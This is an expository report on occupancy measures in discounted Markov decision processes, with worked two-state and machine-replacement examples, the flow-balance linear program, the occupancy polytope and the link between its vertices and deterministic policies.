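# Occupancy Measures in Discounted Markov Decision Processes and the Frontier of Policies That Can Be Optimal

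## Decisions, rewards and discounting

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. The model originated in operations research in the 1950s, and people in economics, ecology, telecommunications and health care have since adopted it. It is also the standard setting of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards it receives. The usual task is to take a given reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and find a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible.

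Without the reward function, the model still specifies the situations, the choices and the odds. Given only these, which policies could turn out to be optimal, and which could never be the single best one? The main tool for answering this is the occupancy measure, a list of how many times the agent can expect to be in each situation, with later visits counting for less.

Several lines of research deal with rewards that are not known in advance. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) point out in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that a designer may know a system's environment without knowing exactly which reward the system will optimise, and that anyone reasoning about future systems is in much the same position. Ridel and Cohen (2026) study agents that explore an unknown environment first and learn the reward only afterwards, in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*.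 In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent has to act well on a new reward without further training or planning. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) propose a common scheme for this setting in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*.

### States, actions and policies

An MDP has a set of states (the situations), a set of actions (the choices) and transition probabilities. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The sets of states and actions are finite unless stated otherwise. At each time step, the agent observes its state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state according to P.

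In a Markov decision process, the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. If earlier history matters, the modeller has to include the relevant part of it in the state.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses the example of a machine that is either good or worn. The owner can keep it or replace it. Keeping a good machine earns 1, and half the time the machine is worn by the next step. Keeping a worn machine earns 0.2 and leaves it worn. Replacement costs 0.5 and always gives a good machine at the next step.

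A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy fixes one action in each state, such as keeping a good machine and replacing a worn one. A stochastic policy fixes the probability of each action in each state. Rawat gives the example of a cautious maintenance crew that keeps the machine with probability 0.1 whatever its condition. Both policies are stationary, meaning that the rule depends only on the current state, not on the time or the history. More generally, a policy could depend on everything that has happened so far and also choose actions at random.

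With m actions available in each of n states, there are mⁿ deterministic stationary policies. The machine owner has four, but the number grows quickly with the number of states. Di Ventura and colleagues run tests on a grid of four rooms with 104 states and 4 actions. This grid is tiny by the standards of the field, yet it has 4¹⁰⁴ such policies, a number with 63 digits.

### Rewards, returns and values

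A state reward, r(s), depends only on the state. A state-action reward, r(s, a), also depends on the action taken there, as in the machine example, where keeping and replacing the machine have different rewards. Some definitions also let the reward depend on the next state. Averaging over the possible next states turns such a reward into a state-action reward with the same expected totals, so this report loses little by omitting that version.

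The choice between state rewards and state-action rewards matters more. Turner and colleagues use state rewards, and so does *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), which also concerns agents trained before the reward is known. Textbooks tend to use state-action rewards. A state reward is a state-action reward that is the same for every action, so the class of state-action rewards is larger and gives a policy more chances to be optimal.

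The agent cares about the whole stream of rewards, with later ones counting for less. If it receives r₀ now, r₁ at the next step, r₂ after that and so on, its return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount rate, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. (Many texts call it the discount factor.) *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) compares discounting to inflation, since the same reward is worth less the later it comes. Discounting also has a mathematical job, which is to keep an endless sum finite. A reward of 1 at every step gives 1 + γ + γ² + …, and this adds up to 1/(1−γ): 2 when γ is 1/2, 10 when γ is 0.9, 100 when γ is 0.99. So γ sets, roughly, how many steps ahead matter.

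The value of a state s under a policy π, written V^π(s), is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with navigation on a grid. The agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching a goal and 0 until then, so a policy that reaches it in d steps has value γᵈ, and the best policy takes the shortest path.

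An optimal policy is one whose value is at least as high as that of every other policy, from every starting state. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a discounted MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, even when the alternatives include policies that use the full history and randomise. The idea behind the proof is that the most an agent can still collect from a state onwards does not depend on how it got there, so memory does not help. Randomising does not help either, because a random choice between two actions yields the average of their values, which is never higher than the better of the two. The result requires the agent to see its state. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) notes that when the agent has only partial observations, there need not be one stationary policy that is best from every state.

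The theorem makes the question about unknown rewards manageable because each of the infinitely many reward functions has an optimal policy in the same finite list.

A reward can have more than one optimal policy. If the reward is 0 everywhere, every policy earns 0 and is optimal, so being optimal for some reward doesn't distinguish one policy from another. The useful property is being strictly best for some reward. "Non-dominated" will refer to this property, with some care needed for policies that produce the same visits.

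### The Bellman equation

Write V(s), with no policy attached, for the optimal value of a state: the expected return under an optimal policy. The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the optimal values of neighbouring states together. The optimal value of a state is the reward for the best action there plus γ times the expected optimal value of the next state:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

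Each state has one such equation, and together the equations have exactly one solution. Any action that attains the maximum is optimal in that state. If we use the action that a fixed policy π chooses instead of maximizing over actions, the solution is V^π.

With γ = 0.9, Rawat's optimal values are about 5.34 for a good machine and 4.31 for a worn one. Replacing a worn machine is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 5.34, or about 4.31. Keeping it is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.31, or about 4.08, so replacing it is slightly better.

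### An example with two states

Calculations throughout will use an even smaller MDP with two states, A and B. In each state, the agent can stay or move to the other, and the chosen action always succeeds. The agent starts in A, and γ = 1/2.

Suppose the reward is a state reward of 1 in B and 0 in A. The agent receives the reward of the state it is in, starting with the first step. The Bellman equations are

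V(A) = 0 + ½ max[V(A), V(B)]
V(B) = 1 + ½ max[V(B), V(A)]

The agent receives a reward of 1 in B and 0 in A, so it should probably stay in B and move there from A. Staying in B gives V(B) = 1 + ½V(B), so V(B) = 2. Moving from A to B gives V(A) = ½ × 2 = 1. These values are optimal because both alternatives are worse. Moving from B to A would be worth 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5, which is less than 2, and staying in A for another step would be worth ½ × 1 = 0.5, which is less than 1.

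Value iteration finds the same values without guessing. Starting from 0 for both, it puts the current values into the right-hand sides and repeats with the results. The pairs (V(A), V(B)) are (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 1.5), (0.75, 1.75), and so on, approaching (1, 2). The larger of the two errors halves each time. In general, value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most γ each round, so convergence can be very slow when γ is close to 1.

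Here are all four deterministic policies under the same reward.

| In A | In B | Path from A | Value from A | Value from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | A, A, A, A, … | 0 | 2 |
| stay | move | A, A, A, A, … | 0 | 1 |
| move | stay | A, B, B, B, … | 1 | 2 |
| move | move | A, B, A, B, … | 2/3 | 4/3 |

An agent that starts in A and stays there never uses the action its policy specifies for B. The first two policies differ only in that action, so they produce the same behaviour from A, and the four policies produce only three distinct behaviours.

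If the reward is instead 1 in A and 0 in B, an agent that starts in A should stay there. A state-action reward could give 1 for moving, from either state, and 0 for staying. The best policy then alternates between A and B forever and earns 2, while moving to B and staying there earns 1. Trying a few pairs of numbers suggests that no state reward makes alternation strictly the best, but ruling out every pair takes some geometry.

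### Some words from geometry

With two states, A and B, a reward function is a pair of numbers, one for each state, and so is a list of expected visits. Each pair can be drawn as a point in the plane or as an arrow from the origin to that point. With three states, the plane becomes three-dimensional space. With a hundred, the space can't be drawn, but the terms below keep their meaning.

The *dot product* of two lists of numbers is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, three loaves at 1 each and two cheeses at 4 each cost (3, 2)·(1, 4) = 3 + 8 = 11. Turner and colleagues define value in this way, with the discounted visits as the quantities and the rewards as the prices. If the rewards are drawn as an arrow and the visits as a point, the dot product is how far the point lies in the arrow's direction, times the arrow's length. All points on a line at right angles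 to the arrow therefore have the same value.

A *convex combination* of points is a weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The convex combinations of two points fill the line segment between them, and those of three points not on one line fill a triangle.

The *convex hull* of a set of points is the set of all their convex combinations. If the points are nails in a board, the hull is the area enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. Nails in the middle don't affect the band's shape.

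A *polytope* is the convex hull of finitely many points. In the plane it is a polygon, and in space it is a solid with flat faces, such as a cube. A polytope can also be described as a bounded region defined by finitely many linear inequalities, and much of the theory consists of converting between the two descriptions.

*Vertex.* A vertex is a corner, a point of the polytope that does not lie strictly between two other points of it.

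A *linear program* is the problem of maximizing or minimizing a dot product subject to linear constraints. On a polygon, the maximum can be found by holding a ruler at right angles to the reward arrow and sliding it across the polygon in the arrow's direction. The last place the ruler touches is the answer. This is usually a single vertex, but if the ruler lines up with an edge, the whole edge ties, including the vertices at its ends. On the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the dot products of the corners with the arrow (3, 2) are 0, 12 and 8, so the maximum is at (4, 0). With the arrow (1, 1), every point on the slanted edge ties at 4.

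The Bellman equation is itself a linear program in disguise, as *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (2014) mentions. Replace each maximum by one inequality per action, then look for the smallest values that satisfy them all. For the two-state example with reward 1 in B, the task is to minimise V(A) + V(B) subject to

V(A) ≥ ½V(A) and V(A) ≥ ½V(B)
V(B) ≥ 1 + ½V(B) and V(B) ≥ 1 + ½V(A)

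The third inequality implies that V(B) is at least 2, and the second then implies that V(A) is at least 1. Both inequalities hold with equality at the solution, and they correspond to the optimal actions, which are staying in B and moving in A.

The linear program over state values includes the reward in its constraints, so the reward must be known before the feasible set can be computed. In the linear program over occupancy measures, the reward appears only in the objective, and the constraints depend only on the environment. One can therefore compute the feasible set once and reuse it for different rewards.

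The rest of this report starts by computing the occupancy measure of one policy, then describes the set of all measures an agent can achieve. That set makes it possible to test whether a given measure is strictly best for some reward, and to recover the rewards that make a policy optimal. The next steps are to list all the measures that pass the test and to compare states by their lists. The last step is to approximate these results when there are too many states to compute them exactly.

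## Computing the occupancy measure of one policy

Fix a policy and a starting state. The *state occupancy measure* lists the expected number of visits to each state, where a visit at time t counts for γᵗ:

f(s) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s), with t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here sₜ is the state at time t. The visit at time 0 is not discounted. If the starting state is random, μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. Turner and colleagues call this list a "visit distribution", and others call it an "occupation measure" or "discounted occupancy".

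In the two-state example, an agent that always stays is in A at every step, so f(A) = 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 and f(B) = 0. An agent that moves once and then stays is in A at time 0 and in B at every later step, so f(A) = 1 and f(B) = ½ + ¼ + … = 1. An agent that alternates between the states is in A at even times and in B at odd times, so f(A) = 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3 and f(B) = ½ + ⅛ + 1/32 + … = 2/3.

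The *state-action occupancy measure* keeps a separate count for each action:

x(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

*Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Liu and Li, 2026) defines both measures. Summing x(s, a) over the actions gives f(s). A stationary policy that takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s) has x(s, a) = f(s) π(a | s).

| Policy | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move | State measure (A, B) |
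|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| Move once, then stay | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| Alternate | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | (4/3, 2/3) |

### A linear system in place of an endless sum

Summing the series by hand works when the visits follow a simple pattern. In general, it is easier to solve a system of linear equations, with one equation per state.

To derive the equations, split the visits to a state s′ into the one at time 0 and all the rest. The visit at time 0 contributes μ(s′). Before any later visit, the agent was in some state s one step earlier, and the extra step costs one more factor of γ. Write T^π(s, s′) for the probability that policy π takes the agent from s to s′ in one step, which is P(s′ | s, a) averaged over the actions the policy might choose. Then

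f(s′) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ T^π(s, s′) f(s)

Now arrange the probabilities T^π(s, s′) in a matrix, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. The whole system becomes

f = μ + γ (T^π)ᵀ f

where the raised ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. The Bellman equation for a fixed policy, V = r + γT^πV, has the matrix the original way round. The difference arises because a state's value depends on the states that come after it, while its occupancy depends on the states that come before.

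For the alternating policy the equations are

f(A) = 1 + ½ f(B)
f(B) = ½ f(A)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives f(A) = 1 + ¼ f(A), so f(A) = 4/3 and f(B) = 2/3, as before. For the policy that moves in A and stays in B, nothing leads back to A, so f(A) = 1. Then f(B) = ½ f(A) + ½ f(B), which gives f(B) = 1. For the policy that stays in both states, f(A) = 1 + ½ f(A) and f(B) = ½ f(B), so f(A) = 2 and f(B) = 0.

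The system has exactly one solution. If it had two, their difference g would satisfy g = γ (T^π)ᵀ g. Multiplying by (T^π)ᵀ cannot increase the sum of the entries' absolute values, because it only redistributes the entries with probabilities that add up to 1. The sum for g is therefore at most γ times itself, and since γ is below 1, it must be zero.

The machine from the previous section shows how this works when chance is involved. Suppose the owner keeps a good machine (which wears out half the time) and replaces a worn one, starts with a good machine, and γ = 0.9. Then

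f(good) = 1 + 0.9 [½ f(good) + f(worn)]
f(worn) = 0.9 × ½ f(good)

The solution is f(good) = 200/29, about 6.9, and f(worn) = 90/29, about 3.1.

### Value as a dot product

The value of a policy from the given start is the dot product of its occupancy measure and the reward:

V = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), or V = Σ f(s) r(s) for a state reward.

RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, a chapter of online lecture notes, derives this in a few lines. The return is the sum of γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) over all times. Exactly one state-action pair occurs at each time, so r(sₜ, aₜ) equals the sum of r(s, a) over all pairs, with each term multiplied by 1 if that pair occurs at time t and by 0 if it doesn't. The expectation of this multiplier is the probability that the pair occurs at time t. Grouping the terms by pair then gives r(s, a) the coefficient Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), which is x(s, a). The only step that needs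 care is exchanging the expectation with the infinite sum, which is valid because rewards in a finite MDP are bounded and the weights γᵗ have a finite sum.

If the reward is 1 in B and 0 in A, the reward vector is (0, 1), and its dot products with (2, 0), (1, 1) and (4/3, 2/3) are 0, 1 and 2/3. These are the values starting from A that the previous section found by following the paths. State-action rewards work the same way. If each move earns a reward of 1, alternating earns 4/3 + 2/3 = 2.

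For the machine, with rewards of 1 for keeping and −0.5 for replacing, the value is 200/29 − ½ × 90/29 = 155/29, which matches the 5.34 from the Bellman equation. If the reward for replacing falls to −0.8, the owner can calculate the policy's new value from the same occupancies, without solving anything again, as 200/29 − 0.8 × 90/29 ≈ 4.41. This calculation doesn't show whether the policy is still the best one.

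The method is useful for evaluating one policy under many rewards. If there is one reward and many possible starts, solving the policy's Bellman equation is quicker because the solution gives the policy's value from every start at once.

### Checking the result

Every entry of an occupancy measure is zero or positive. The entries add up to 1/(1−γ), because the agent is always in some state and step t adds γᵗ to the total. In the two-state example, the entries of each of the three measures add up to 2.

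The pair (½, 3/2) also has non-negative entries that add up to 2, yet no policy that starts in A can produce it, since the first step alone adds 1 to A's entry. Checking the flow balance catches this. For every state s′, the visits to s′ must equal the initial visit plus the discounted flow in from other visits:

Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

where the sum on the right runs over all pairs of s and a. For A the right-hand side is at least 1, so an entry of ½ fails.

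Adding up the flow equations for all states gives "total = 1 + γ × total", so a measure that balances at every state must have the correct sum. Checking the sum first still makes sense because it takes one line. Neither check can detect that the system was solved for the wrong policy, since that policy's measure balances too. Comparing x(s, a) / f(s) with the probability that the intended policy gives to a can detect this error.

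### Where calculations go wrong

Many authors multiply the measure by 1−γ, which makes it a probability distribution. Cevher's lecture slides (2025) and *TRAM* (Chehade, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) do this, while Turner and colleagues, RL Theory, and Liu and Li leave the factor out. With the factor, the alternating policy's measure is (2/3, 1/3), the start term in the flow equations becomes (1−γ)μ, and the dot product with the reward has to be divided by 1−γ to give the value.

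Either convention works, but using a normalised measure in an unnormalised formula multiplies the values by 1−γ, which makes them a hundred times too small at γ = 0.99. The ranking of policies at a fixed γ stays the same, so the mistake can go unnoticed until someone compares a value with a number in the original units, such as a price.

AIhub's *The successor representation gamma models and infinite horizon prediction* (2021) uses a subtler variant. It is normalised, but it starts counting at the next step instead of the current one and gives that step full weight. With γ = 1/2, an agent that starts in A and alternates between A and B gets 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, the reverse of the usual normalised measure. Both versions add up to 1, so you can't tell from the sum which one a program has computed. You can tell by setting γ = 0, because the usual measure then puts all its weight on the current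 state, while AIhub's puts it all on the next one.

Leaving out μ is easier to spot, because the system f = γ (T^π)ᵀ f has only the zero solution. Leaving out γ as well gives f = (T^π)ᵀ f, which does have sensible-looking solutions. These are the policy's stationary distributions, long-run proportions that stay the same from one step to the next. Under the alternating policy, the agent spends half its time in A and half in B. Wang, Bowling and Schuurmans, in *Dual Representations for Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the discounted measure is a different object, which depends on where the agent starts.

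Forgetting to transpose T^π can also give a wrong answer. For the policy that moves in A and stays in B, the untransposed matrix gives (1, 0), and the sum of 1 shows that the answer is wrong. The alternating policy has a symmetric matrix, so testing a program on that policy won't reveal this mistake.

Many programs compute the measure by following the policy for k steps and adding up the discounted probabilities. The omitted steps have total weight γᵏ/(1−γ). With γ = ½, ten steps leave out about 0.1% of the total. With γ = 0.99, a hundred steps leave out more than a third, and getting below 1% takes 459 steps. RL Theory's bound on the error from stopping iterative policy evaluation after k rounds contains the same factor γᵏ.

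Scaling the truncated sum up to the right total hides the truncation error. In its first two steps, an agent that moves once and then stays visits A and then B, so its partial sum is (1, ½). Scaling this to a total of 2 gives (4/3, 2/3), which is the measure of the alternating policy. No rescaling can distinguish the two policies, because they do the same thing for the first two steps.

### Recovering a policy from its measure

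Given a state-action measure, divide each entry by its state's total:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b)

where b runs over the actions available in s. For a stationary policy, this simply undoes the multiplication x(s, a) = f(s) π(a | s).

The formula also works when the original policy used memory, though the result may then be a different policy with the same measure. The flow balance holds for any policy, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. Replacing x(s, a) in the flow equations with f(s) times the ratio gives the linear system for the stationary policy that the ratios define. Its only solution is f, so f is that policy's state measure, and multiplying f by the ratios gives x.

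RL Theory uses this result to show that memory is unnecessary for optimal behaviour. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) extends its use to more complicated ways of acting, such as ensembles of policies and policies that change while the agent is learning. It proves that a policy that looks only at the current state can reproduce the occupancy measure of any of them.

Division fails where the state's total is zero. An agent that starts in A and always stays has x(A, stay) = 2 and zero occupancy in B, so the formula gives 0/0 in B, and any choice there is compatible with the measure. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) relies on the fact that policies which differ only in unvisited states have equal occupancy measures. Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, therefore define the result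 of the division as a set of policies, with any probabilities allowed in unvisited states. Their definition is for problems with a fixed number of steps, but the same reasoning applies to discounted problems.

The free choice of action in an unvisited state matters if the agent could end up there. Suppose the reward is 1 in A and 0 in B. Always staying is optimal from A, and a program might choose "stay" in B too. An agent that ended up in B would then remain there and earn nothing, although moving to A would earn ½ × 2 = 1. One remedy is to compute the measure from a start distribution that gives every state some probability, so that no state has a total of zero.

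The recovered policy can depend on the starting state in another way. An agent might alternate between A and B if it starts in A, but stay put if it starts in B. The division then gives "move in B" for the start in A and "stay in B" for the start in B. No stationary policy can do both, so each starting state needs its own policy.

### Different behaviour with the same measure

Suppose the agent tosses a biased coin once, at the beginning. With probability 1/3 it stays in A for ever, and otherwise it moves to B and stays there. Its state measure is the weighted average

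⅓ (2, 0) + ⅔ (1, 1) = (4/3, 2/3)

which is also the measure of alternating. Every state reward therefore gives the two policies the same expected return. With a reward of 1 in A, it is 4/3.

The returns themselves differ. The alternating policy always gives a return of 4/3, while the coin-tossing policy gives 2 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0 for the alternating policy and ⅓ × (2/3)² + ⅔ × (1/3)² = 2/9 for the coin-tossing policy.

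These two policies do have different state-action measures. The coin-tosser's is 2/3 each for staying in A, moving from A and staying in B, and 0 for moving from B. With a reward of 1 for each move, its mean return would therefore be 2/3, against 2 for alternating. But the state-action measure doesn't determine the variance of the return either. Dividing the coin-tosser's state-action measure by its state measure gives a stationary policy that stays in B and tosses a fair coin at every step in A to decide whether to leave. This policy has the same state-action measure as the single biased toss, and the same mean return of 4/3 when the reward is 1 in A. Its variance is 8/63, or about 0.13, compared with about 0.22 for the single toss.

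Even the probability of ever reaching a state can be hard to infer from the measure. The entry for B is 2/3 in all three cases. The alternating agent always reaches B at the second step, and the agent that tosses a fair coin at every step eventually reaches it with probability 1. The agent that tosses a biased coin once reaches it with probability only 2/3.

The occupancy measure also omits the order of visits. The alternating agent returns to A after visiting B, while the coin-tosser never does. To penalise such returns, a designer has to include in the state whether the agent has been to B. This splits A into "A before B" and "A after B". The alternating agent has occupancy 1 in the first and 1/3 in the second, while the coin-tosser has 4/3 and 0, so an ordinary state reward can now distinguish them.

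So the measure determines the expected discounted return for any reward that depends only on the current state and action. It contains no other information, because each entry is the expected discounted return when the reward is 1 for that state-action pair and 0 for all others.

Some kinds of risk can be computed from the occupancy measure. Chehade and colleagues consider hazards such as time spent near a barrier, and measure the risk by the expected share of visits to the dangerous states. They argue that variance can be a bad guide to this risk, because when the environment and policy are both deterministic, the return has no variance even if the agent always drives through the danger zone. The occupancy measure is the right summary for exposure to known dangerous states, but assessing the risk of an unusually bad run requires the distribution of returns.

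*A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (2024) proposes a way to get this distribution for rewards that are not known in advance. It replaces the average number of visits with a probability distribution over the discounted visits of single runs. For the coin-tosser, the visits are (2, 0) with probability 1/3 and (1, 1) with probability 2/3. Taking the dot product of each vector with a reward vector gives every possible return and its probability. The average of the visit vectors, weighted by probability, is the ordinary occupancy measure.

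### From the successor representation to dual methods

In reinforcement learning, the idea goes back to Dayan's *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (1993). Temporal difference learning improves the estimate for one state by using the estimate for the state that follows it. Dayan wanted what a program learns about one state to carry over to similar ones. He argued that two states should count as similar if similar states tend to follow them, and illustrated the approach with a navigation task.

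His successor representation describes each state by its expected future visits. In today's discounted form, it is a matrix M whose row for state s is the occupancy measure of the policy when it starts in s. For the alternating policy, the row for A is (4/3, 2/3) and the row for B is (2/3, 4/3). In general, M = (I − γT^π)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying M by the vector of state rewards gives the value of every state. Dayan also showed that temporal difference methods can learn the representation from experience.

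In 2007, Wang and colleagues rewrote the field's standard algorithms to use visits instead of values. They found that the measure from a single start is enough to evaluate a policy, but they saw no way to improve the policy with it. If the policy alternates and the reward is 1 in B, the measure from A gives the value from A, 2/3, but deciding whether to stay in B requires the value from B. The second row of M gives that value: (2/3, 4/3) · (0, 1) = 4/3. Staying in B for one more step and then alternating is worth 1 + ½ × 4/3 = 5/3, which is more than 4/3, so the policy should change in B.

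Wang and colleagues therefore worked with the whole matrix, which they identified as a variant of Dayan's representation, and with a larger one that has a row for each state-action pair. For the four-room grid with 104 states, this means storing the 10,816 entries of M instead of 104 values. They acknowledge that many of their dual algorithms give the same results as the usual ones. They hoped the dual algorithms would have an advantage in approximation, because estimates of values can grow without limit and probabilities cannot. Wang, Bowling and colleagues (2007) then studied when the dual algorithms converge.

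The word "dual" comes from linear programming. In the linear program over state values, the inequality for each state-action pair has a multiplier, which is the rate at which the optimum changes as the inequality tightens. Wang and colleagues treat these multipliers as the unknowns of a second linear program, whose solution is the state-action occupancy measure of an optimal policy (normalised, in their version).

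The two-state example shows why. With a reward of 1 in B and a start in A, the optimal value is V(A) = 1. Raising the reward for moving from A by a small amount ε raises V(A) by ε, because the optimal policy makes that move once. Raising the reward for staying in B by ε also raises V(A) by ε, because the agent collects the increase at every step from the second onwards, and ½ε + ¼ε + … = ε. A small increase for either of the other two pairs doesn't change V(A), because the optimal policy never uses them. The multipliers are therefore 0, 1, 1 and 0, the same as the row for "move once, then stay" in the table above.

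The constraints of the second program are non-negativity and flow balance. Neither depends on a particular policy, so both apply to the occupancy measures of all policies.

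## Describing every occupancy measure an agent can achieve

Every occupancy measure is non-negative and satisfies the flow balance at every state. Conversely, any list of non-negative numbers that satisfies the flow balance is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. These linear constraints describe exactly the occupancy measures an agent can achieve, so there is no need to go through the policies one by one.

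In the two-state example, write the four counts in the order (A stay, A move, B stay, B move) as (p, q, u, v). The agent starts in A. It enters A by staying there or by moving from B, and it enters B by moving from A or by staying there. With γ = ½, the flow equations are

p + q = 1 + ½(p + v)
u + v = ½(q + u)

The equation for B gives q = u + 2v, and putting this into the equation for A gives p = 2 − 2u − 3v. So u and v determine the other two counts, and each solution is a point (u, v) in the plane. No count may be negative, which means u ≥ 0, v ≥ 0 and 2u + 3v ≤ 2. These inequalities enclose a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2/3). With all four counts written out, the corners are

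- (2, 0, 0, 0), always stay
- (0, 1, 1, 0), move once, then stay
- (0, 4/3, 0, 2/3), alternate.

For any finite MDP, Liu and Li write the constraints as (D − γP)x = μ with x ≥ 0. The matrix P has one column of transition probabilities for each state-action pair, and D is a matrix of zeros and ones that adds up the counts in each state. Each solution's entries add up to 1/(1−γ), so the solutions form a bounded set, called the *occupancy polytope*.

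### Every solution comes from a policy

The proof is the same as the previous section's argument for dividing each entry by its state's total. That argument used only the flow equations and the fact that the entries are non-negative, so it applies even if we don't assume that x is the measure of some policy. Dividing the entries of any non-negative solution x in this way therefore gives a stationary policy whose measure is x.

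For instance, the point u = v = ¼ inside the triangle gives x = (¾, ¾, ¼, ¼). Dividing each entry by its state's total, 3/2 or 1/2, gives a policy that chooses each action with probability ½ in both states. The list (−1, 2, 0, 1) also satisfies both flow equations and sums to 2, but no policy corresponds to it, because the agent would have to stay in A with probability −1 and move with probability 2.

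When the number of steps is fixed, each step has its own counts and the policy may change with time. Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*, prove the corresponding result by working forward in time and choosing action probabilities at each step that match the counts. If the agent can't be in a state at a given step, they have the policy take action 1 there, so that each solution gives exactly one policy.

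Rawat describes a one-to-one match between stationary policies and solutions without any such rule. The match holds if the agent has some chance of starting in every state, as his formulation assumes, because no total f(s) is then zero. It fails in the two-state example, where every policy that stays in A has the measure (2, 0, 0, 0).

### Two linear programs

Given a reward function, finding the best policy is a linear program over the occupancy polytope:

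maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)
subject to (D − γP)x = μ and x ≥ 0.

Its partner is the program over state values, with the states now weighted by the start distribution:

minimise Σ μ(s) V(s)
subject to V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every s and a.

On the grid with 104 states and 4 actions, the value program has 104 unknowns and 416 inequalities. The occupancy program has 416 unknowns and 104 equations, plus the requirement that no count be negative.

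To see why the two programs have the same optimum, take any V and x that satisfy their constraints. Let g(s, a) be the left-hand side of the value inequality minus the right-hand side, so that g is never negative. Multiply each g(s, a) by x(s, a) and add everything up. By the flow equations, the terms containing V add up to Σ μ(s)V(s), which leaves

Σ μ(s) V(s) − Σ r(s, a) x(s, a) = Σ g(s, a) x(s, a) ≥ 0

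So each feasible V gives an upper bound on the return of every policy. If V is the optimal value function, g is zero for the actions that an optimal policy takes, and the bound equals the optimal return.

When V is the optimal value function, g(s, a) is also the amount an agent loses by taking a once in s and acting optimally afterwards. If the reward is 1 in B and 0 in A, the optimal values are 1 in A and 2 in B. Staying in A or moving from B then loses ½, and the other two state-action pairs lose nothing. An agent that always stays in A does so 2 times, after discounting, so it earns 1 − 2 × ½ = 0. An agent that alternates moves from B 2/3 times, after discounting, so it earns 1 − 2/3 × ½ = 2/3. Both results agree with the earlier table.

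The start distribution matters if the program is meant to find the value of every state. Suppose the reward is 1 in A and 0 in B. With all the weight on A, the program minimises V(A) alone and gets the correct 2, but V(B) may be anything between 1 and 2, when its correct value is 1. Rawat avoids this by giving every state a positive weight, and any positive weights work.

This approach is nearly as old as the MDP. Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, trace the reduction to a linear program to Alan Manne and Guy de Ghellinck in 1960, François d'Epenoux in 1963, and Arie Hordijk and Lodewijk Kallenberg in 1981. For the description of the polytope's vertices, they cite a 1970 book by Cyrus Derman and later work by Eitan Altman and Adam Shwartz. Many current authors take both results from Martin Puterman's textbook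 *Markov Decision Processes* (1994). According to Mifrani and Noll, Puterman saw two advantages of linear programming over value iteration and related methods. Resource limits can be added directly as constraints, and existing tools can determine how sensitive the answer is to the rewards.

### Vertices and deterministic policies

Each corner of the triangle is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. More generally, the vertices of any occupancy polytope are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies.

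To prove that a deterministic policy's measure x is a vertex, suppose it lay strictly between two other points of the polytope, y and z. Then x is a weighted average of y and z with positive weights. Since y and z have no negative entries, both must be zero wherever x is zero, which includes every action the policy never takes. Without those actions, the flow equations reduce to the policy's own linear system, which has a single solution. Hence y = z = x, which contradicts the assumption that y and z differ from x, so x is a vertex.

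For the other direction, take a policy that randomises in some state s that it visits, choosing action a there part of the time. Let x₁ be the measure if it always chose a in s, and x₂ the measure if it never did, with everything else unchanged. Write f₁(s) and f₂(s) for the visits to s in the two cases. Both are positive, because the agent gets to s for the first time before its choice there has any effect. The average b x₁ + (1−b) x₂ is the measure of a policy that chooses a in s with probability

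b f₁(s) / (b f₁(s) + (1−b) f₂(s))

and otherwise behaves as before. As b runs from 0 to 1, so does this probability. Some value of b therefore gives the original policy, whose measure lies strictly between x₁ and x₂ and can't be a vertex.

Müller and Montúfar prove a version of this in which the measure moves along a straight line as the policy changes in one state, though not at a constant speed. Suppose an agent stays in B and tosses a fair coin in A. Its measure is (2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0), which is 1/3 of the measure for always staying, (2, 0, 0, 0), plus 2/3 of the measure for leaving A at once, (0, 1, 1, 0). The weights are unequal even though the coin is fair, because an agent that stays in A makes twice as many discounted visits there as one that leaves at once.

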